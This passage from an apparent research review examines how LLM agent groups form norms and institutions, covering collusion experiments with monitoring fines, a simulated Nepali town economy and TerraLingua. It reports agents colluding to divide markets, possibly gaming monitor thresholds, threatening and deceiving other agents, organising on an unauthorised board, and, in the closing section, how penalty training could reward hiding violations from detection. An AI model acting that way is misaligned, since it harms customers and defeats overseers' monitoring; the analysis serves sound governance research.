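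Agents may not respond to punishment as people do, either. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered the agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. How much punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it gave out in the next. The paper attributes the fall in contributions to the cost of punishing, because the agents also contributed less when the researchers renamed the sanction.

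### Public rules for colluding sellers

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) imposed an institution from outside. Two agents ran competing firms that could each make two products, and each product's price fell as the firms made more of it. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they could collude by each leaving one product to the other.

Suppose two firms sell the same two products. The first product costs one firm 40 to make and the other firm 50, and the second product has the reverse costs. Demand for each product falls steadily as its price rises, reaching zero at 100. In the standard theory of such markets, each product sells for about 63 if the firms compete and 70 if they divide the market. Dividing it raises each firm's profit by about a quarter.

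The researchers compared three versions of the market, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the agents' instructions included a written ban. In the third, software monitored the firms' output and market shares and applied published rules. It began with a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could then suspend the firm. Firms could regain good standing by competing again for a few rounds. In the example above, a 35% fine deters a firm that expects to pay it in more than about 56% of rounds, and a 75% fine deters a firm that expects to pay it in more than about 26%.

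The researchers graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Public rules with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The fines reduced collusion in all six pairings of models, while the ban alone made little difference. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban, with an average grade of 3.60 compared with 2.93 without it. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of copies, so these results don't support the hope that a market with several developers' agents would be more competitive.

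The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The software imposed fines based on market concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same two measures to grade collusion. Agents that learned to keep both low would score well whether or not customers paid less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. The notices also advised firms to diversify, so part of the effect may have come from clearer instructions. The threat of a fine was often not enough, since 81 of the 90 runs needed at least one warning or penalty.

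A detailed written rule worked perfectly for Abdullah X's agents, but the written ban barely affected these sellers. Abdullah X's agents gave up only one point by asking for approval, getting 9 instead of 10, and they could easily tell whether they had permission. The sellers were told to maximise long-run profit, and a firm that gradually makes more of its cheaper product may not recognise that it is dividing a market. Written rules probably work best when agents lose little by obeying and violations are obvious, but no experiment has varied these two conditions separately.

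### Societies that run for weeks

Most of these experiments last a few dozen rounds, which leaves little time for norms to develop. Only some of the longer simulations are controlled experiments, in which researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same.

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulated copy of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents worked, shopped and talked, and those that owned businesses could set prices and wages. Most runs covered two simulated weeks.

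When the researchers made tourists arrive 12 times as often, business revenue rose to 4.62 times its earlier level. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could have been chance, so they fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Agents changed the price of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale. The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still had 96.7% of the money nearly two weeks later. The researchers estimate that agents spent 3% to 4% of such a windfall, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50%.

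Fines and wages affect behaviour only if agents respond to money, and these agents hardly did. However, Regmi and colleagues say the simulation's design partly explains the fixed prices. In each run, agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in about 28,000 actions, and the researchers didn't test whether a reminder would have changed this.

The town was also a poor place for norms to form. About 95% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could be in. The agents kept sending invitations despite thousands of messages explaining the limit.

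The length of the run also mattered. The ranking of agents by wealth looked almost fixed after two weeks but changed more in longer runs. The correlation between the first and last rankings was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 in four runs of 12 weeks and 0.75 in a single run of 26 weeks.

TerraLingua, a simulated world built by the technology company Cognizant, gives agents more time to leave written records, which later agents can read and extend. The agents gather energy to survive, can talk only to others nearby, and know that they will die. According to Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026), agents recorded routes, said farewell before dying and wrote a proposal for sharing energy.

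One agent ordered all the others to report to a particular location and threatened those who refused. Others answered with a "Freedom Manifesto" declaring that "mandates are outdated". The order had the form of a rule because it included a threat, but a threat means little unless someone can carry it out. Another agent posted a false warning about a food site to eat there without competition, which shows that lasting records can mislead later agents as well as help them.

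Cognizant, which built the world, selected these observations and doesn't say how often such things happened. The agents had also learned from human writing, which includes many manifestos and last words. TerraLingua could support controlled experiments, such as comparing worlds with and without lasting records, but these anecdotes don't come from one.

The AI Village and Moltbook are less controlled than laboratory experiments. The AI Village, a public project that the organisation Sage started in 2025, gives agents from several developers their own computers, a shared chat and a common goal. Its first agents raised about $2,000 for charity, which shows that such a group can get something done. The result can't show what the rules contributed, because there was no second village with different rules to compare it with.

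Bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have debated philosophy and drafted manifestos. Cognizant says little on the site lasts long enough to shape later behaviour, but it is promoting its own alternative. People set up and instruct the agents, so an apparent norm among them may have come from their owners.

### Who creates the first institution

An institution can be worth having once it exists and still not be worth founding. Anagnou, Salge and Lewis (2025), in *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem*, describe this with a mathematical model of 20 agents that share a resource. Contributing costs 1. Some contributors also act as monitors, who each make five checks at a total cost of 0.5 and share a fifth of all contributions as payment. A free rider loses 1 each time a monitor catches it, so its expected loss is

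5 × (number of monitors) / 20.

With one monitor, a free-rider's expected loss is 0.25, so free-riding is the better choice. With about four monitors, the expected loss reaches 1 and contributing becomes worthwhile. But an agent that starts as the only contributor and monitor spends 1.5 and gets back 0.04 from the shared resource and 0.2 in pay, a net loss of 1.26. The others lose only a little to its checks, so no self-interested agent wants to go first.

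Anagnou and colleagues found that mistaken beliefs can help agents establish an institution. If agents overestimate the risk of punishment, perhaps because they think the institution already exists, fewer founders are needed. Random errors also help, especially if agents' perceptions vary widely, which they might not in a population of copies. But developers shouldn't want a society that depends on its members' mistakes. In the model, agents establish institutions by copying successful strategies, and nobody has checked whether language models do the same.

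A less devious solution is for someone outside the group to pay the starting costs. For example, a platform's owner can hire monitors before any agents join. In Törnberg's proposed journal for research agents, MoltJournal, operators would have to earn credits by reviewing others' papers before they could publish their own. He expects some to write superficial reviews for the credits, so the journal would also need to check the reviews.

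On the open internet, no owner can do this for everyone. Human groups have sometimes done so without an owner, and *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites experiments in which people moved to groups with sanctions or voted on whether to adopt them.

Agents may also create the first institution before anyone decides they should. Törnberg writes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident developed shared conventions and a division of labour on their unauthorised board. This was an effective informal organisation with a harmful purpose. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that people should have a say in the values built into agents' institutions as long as people bear the consequences, even if AI systems eventually run those institutions. Törnberg would likewise have people set the purposes and acceptable risks and let agents choose the methods.

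### Norms as continued training

An agent's developmental training could continue after its release. It could keep learning norms from the society it joins, as people do from colleagues and neighbours. Its peers there would respond to what it does, unlike the peers in a scripted childhood.

An agent can pick up norms through its memory without changing the underlying model. The forum post *Alignment as a Group Property* argues that whoever decides what a group of agents remembers partly governs the group, because memory determines which past dealings influence later decisions. This is plausible, but in the simulated town, deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect on the economy, while switching to a different model changed every outcome the researchers compared. However, the memory test had only six matched pairs of runs, and memory might affect norms without changing wealth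 or wages.

Developers could also retrain a model on its own or other agents' past warnings, fines and recoveries. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose this as "reinforcement learning through institutional feedback". The model could imitate agents that obeyed the rules, or learn to maximise its profit minus any penalties. The researchers haven't tested either version.

The second version could teach agents to conceal violations. Suppose breaking a rule gains an agent 0.8, the fine is 2, and half of violations are detected. Breaking the rule is then worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 on average, so the agent learns to obey. But if the agent finds a way to halve the detection rate, breaking the rule is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the same training rewards concealment. An agent that imitates law-abiding examples wouldn't have this incentive, though it might not know what to do in situations the examples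 don't cover.

The norms themselves may also be bad. An agent that learns from a market run by a cartel will learn to keep prices high, and one that joins a population stuck in a harmful practice may adopt it and pass it on. At OpenAI, training reinforced the unauthorised communication that agents had begun among themselves. Developers who let their agents keep learning from other agents after release therefore need to repeat their solo tests and compare the results with those of a copy kept out of the group.
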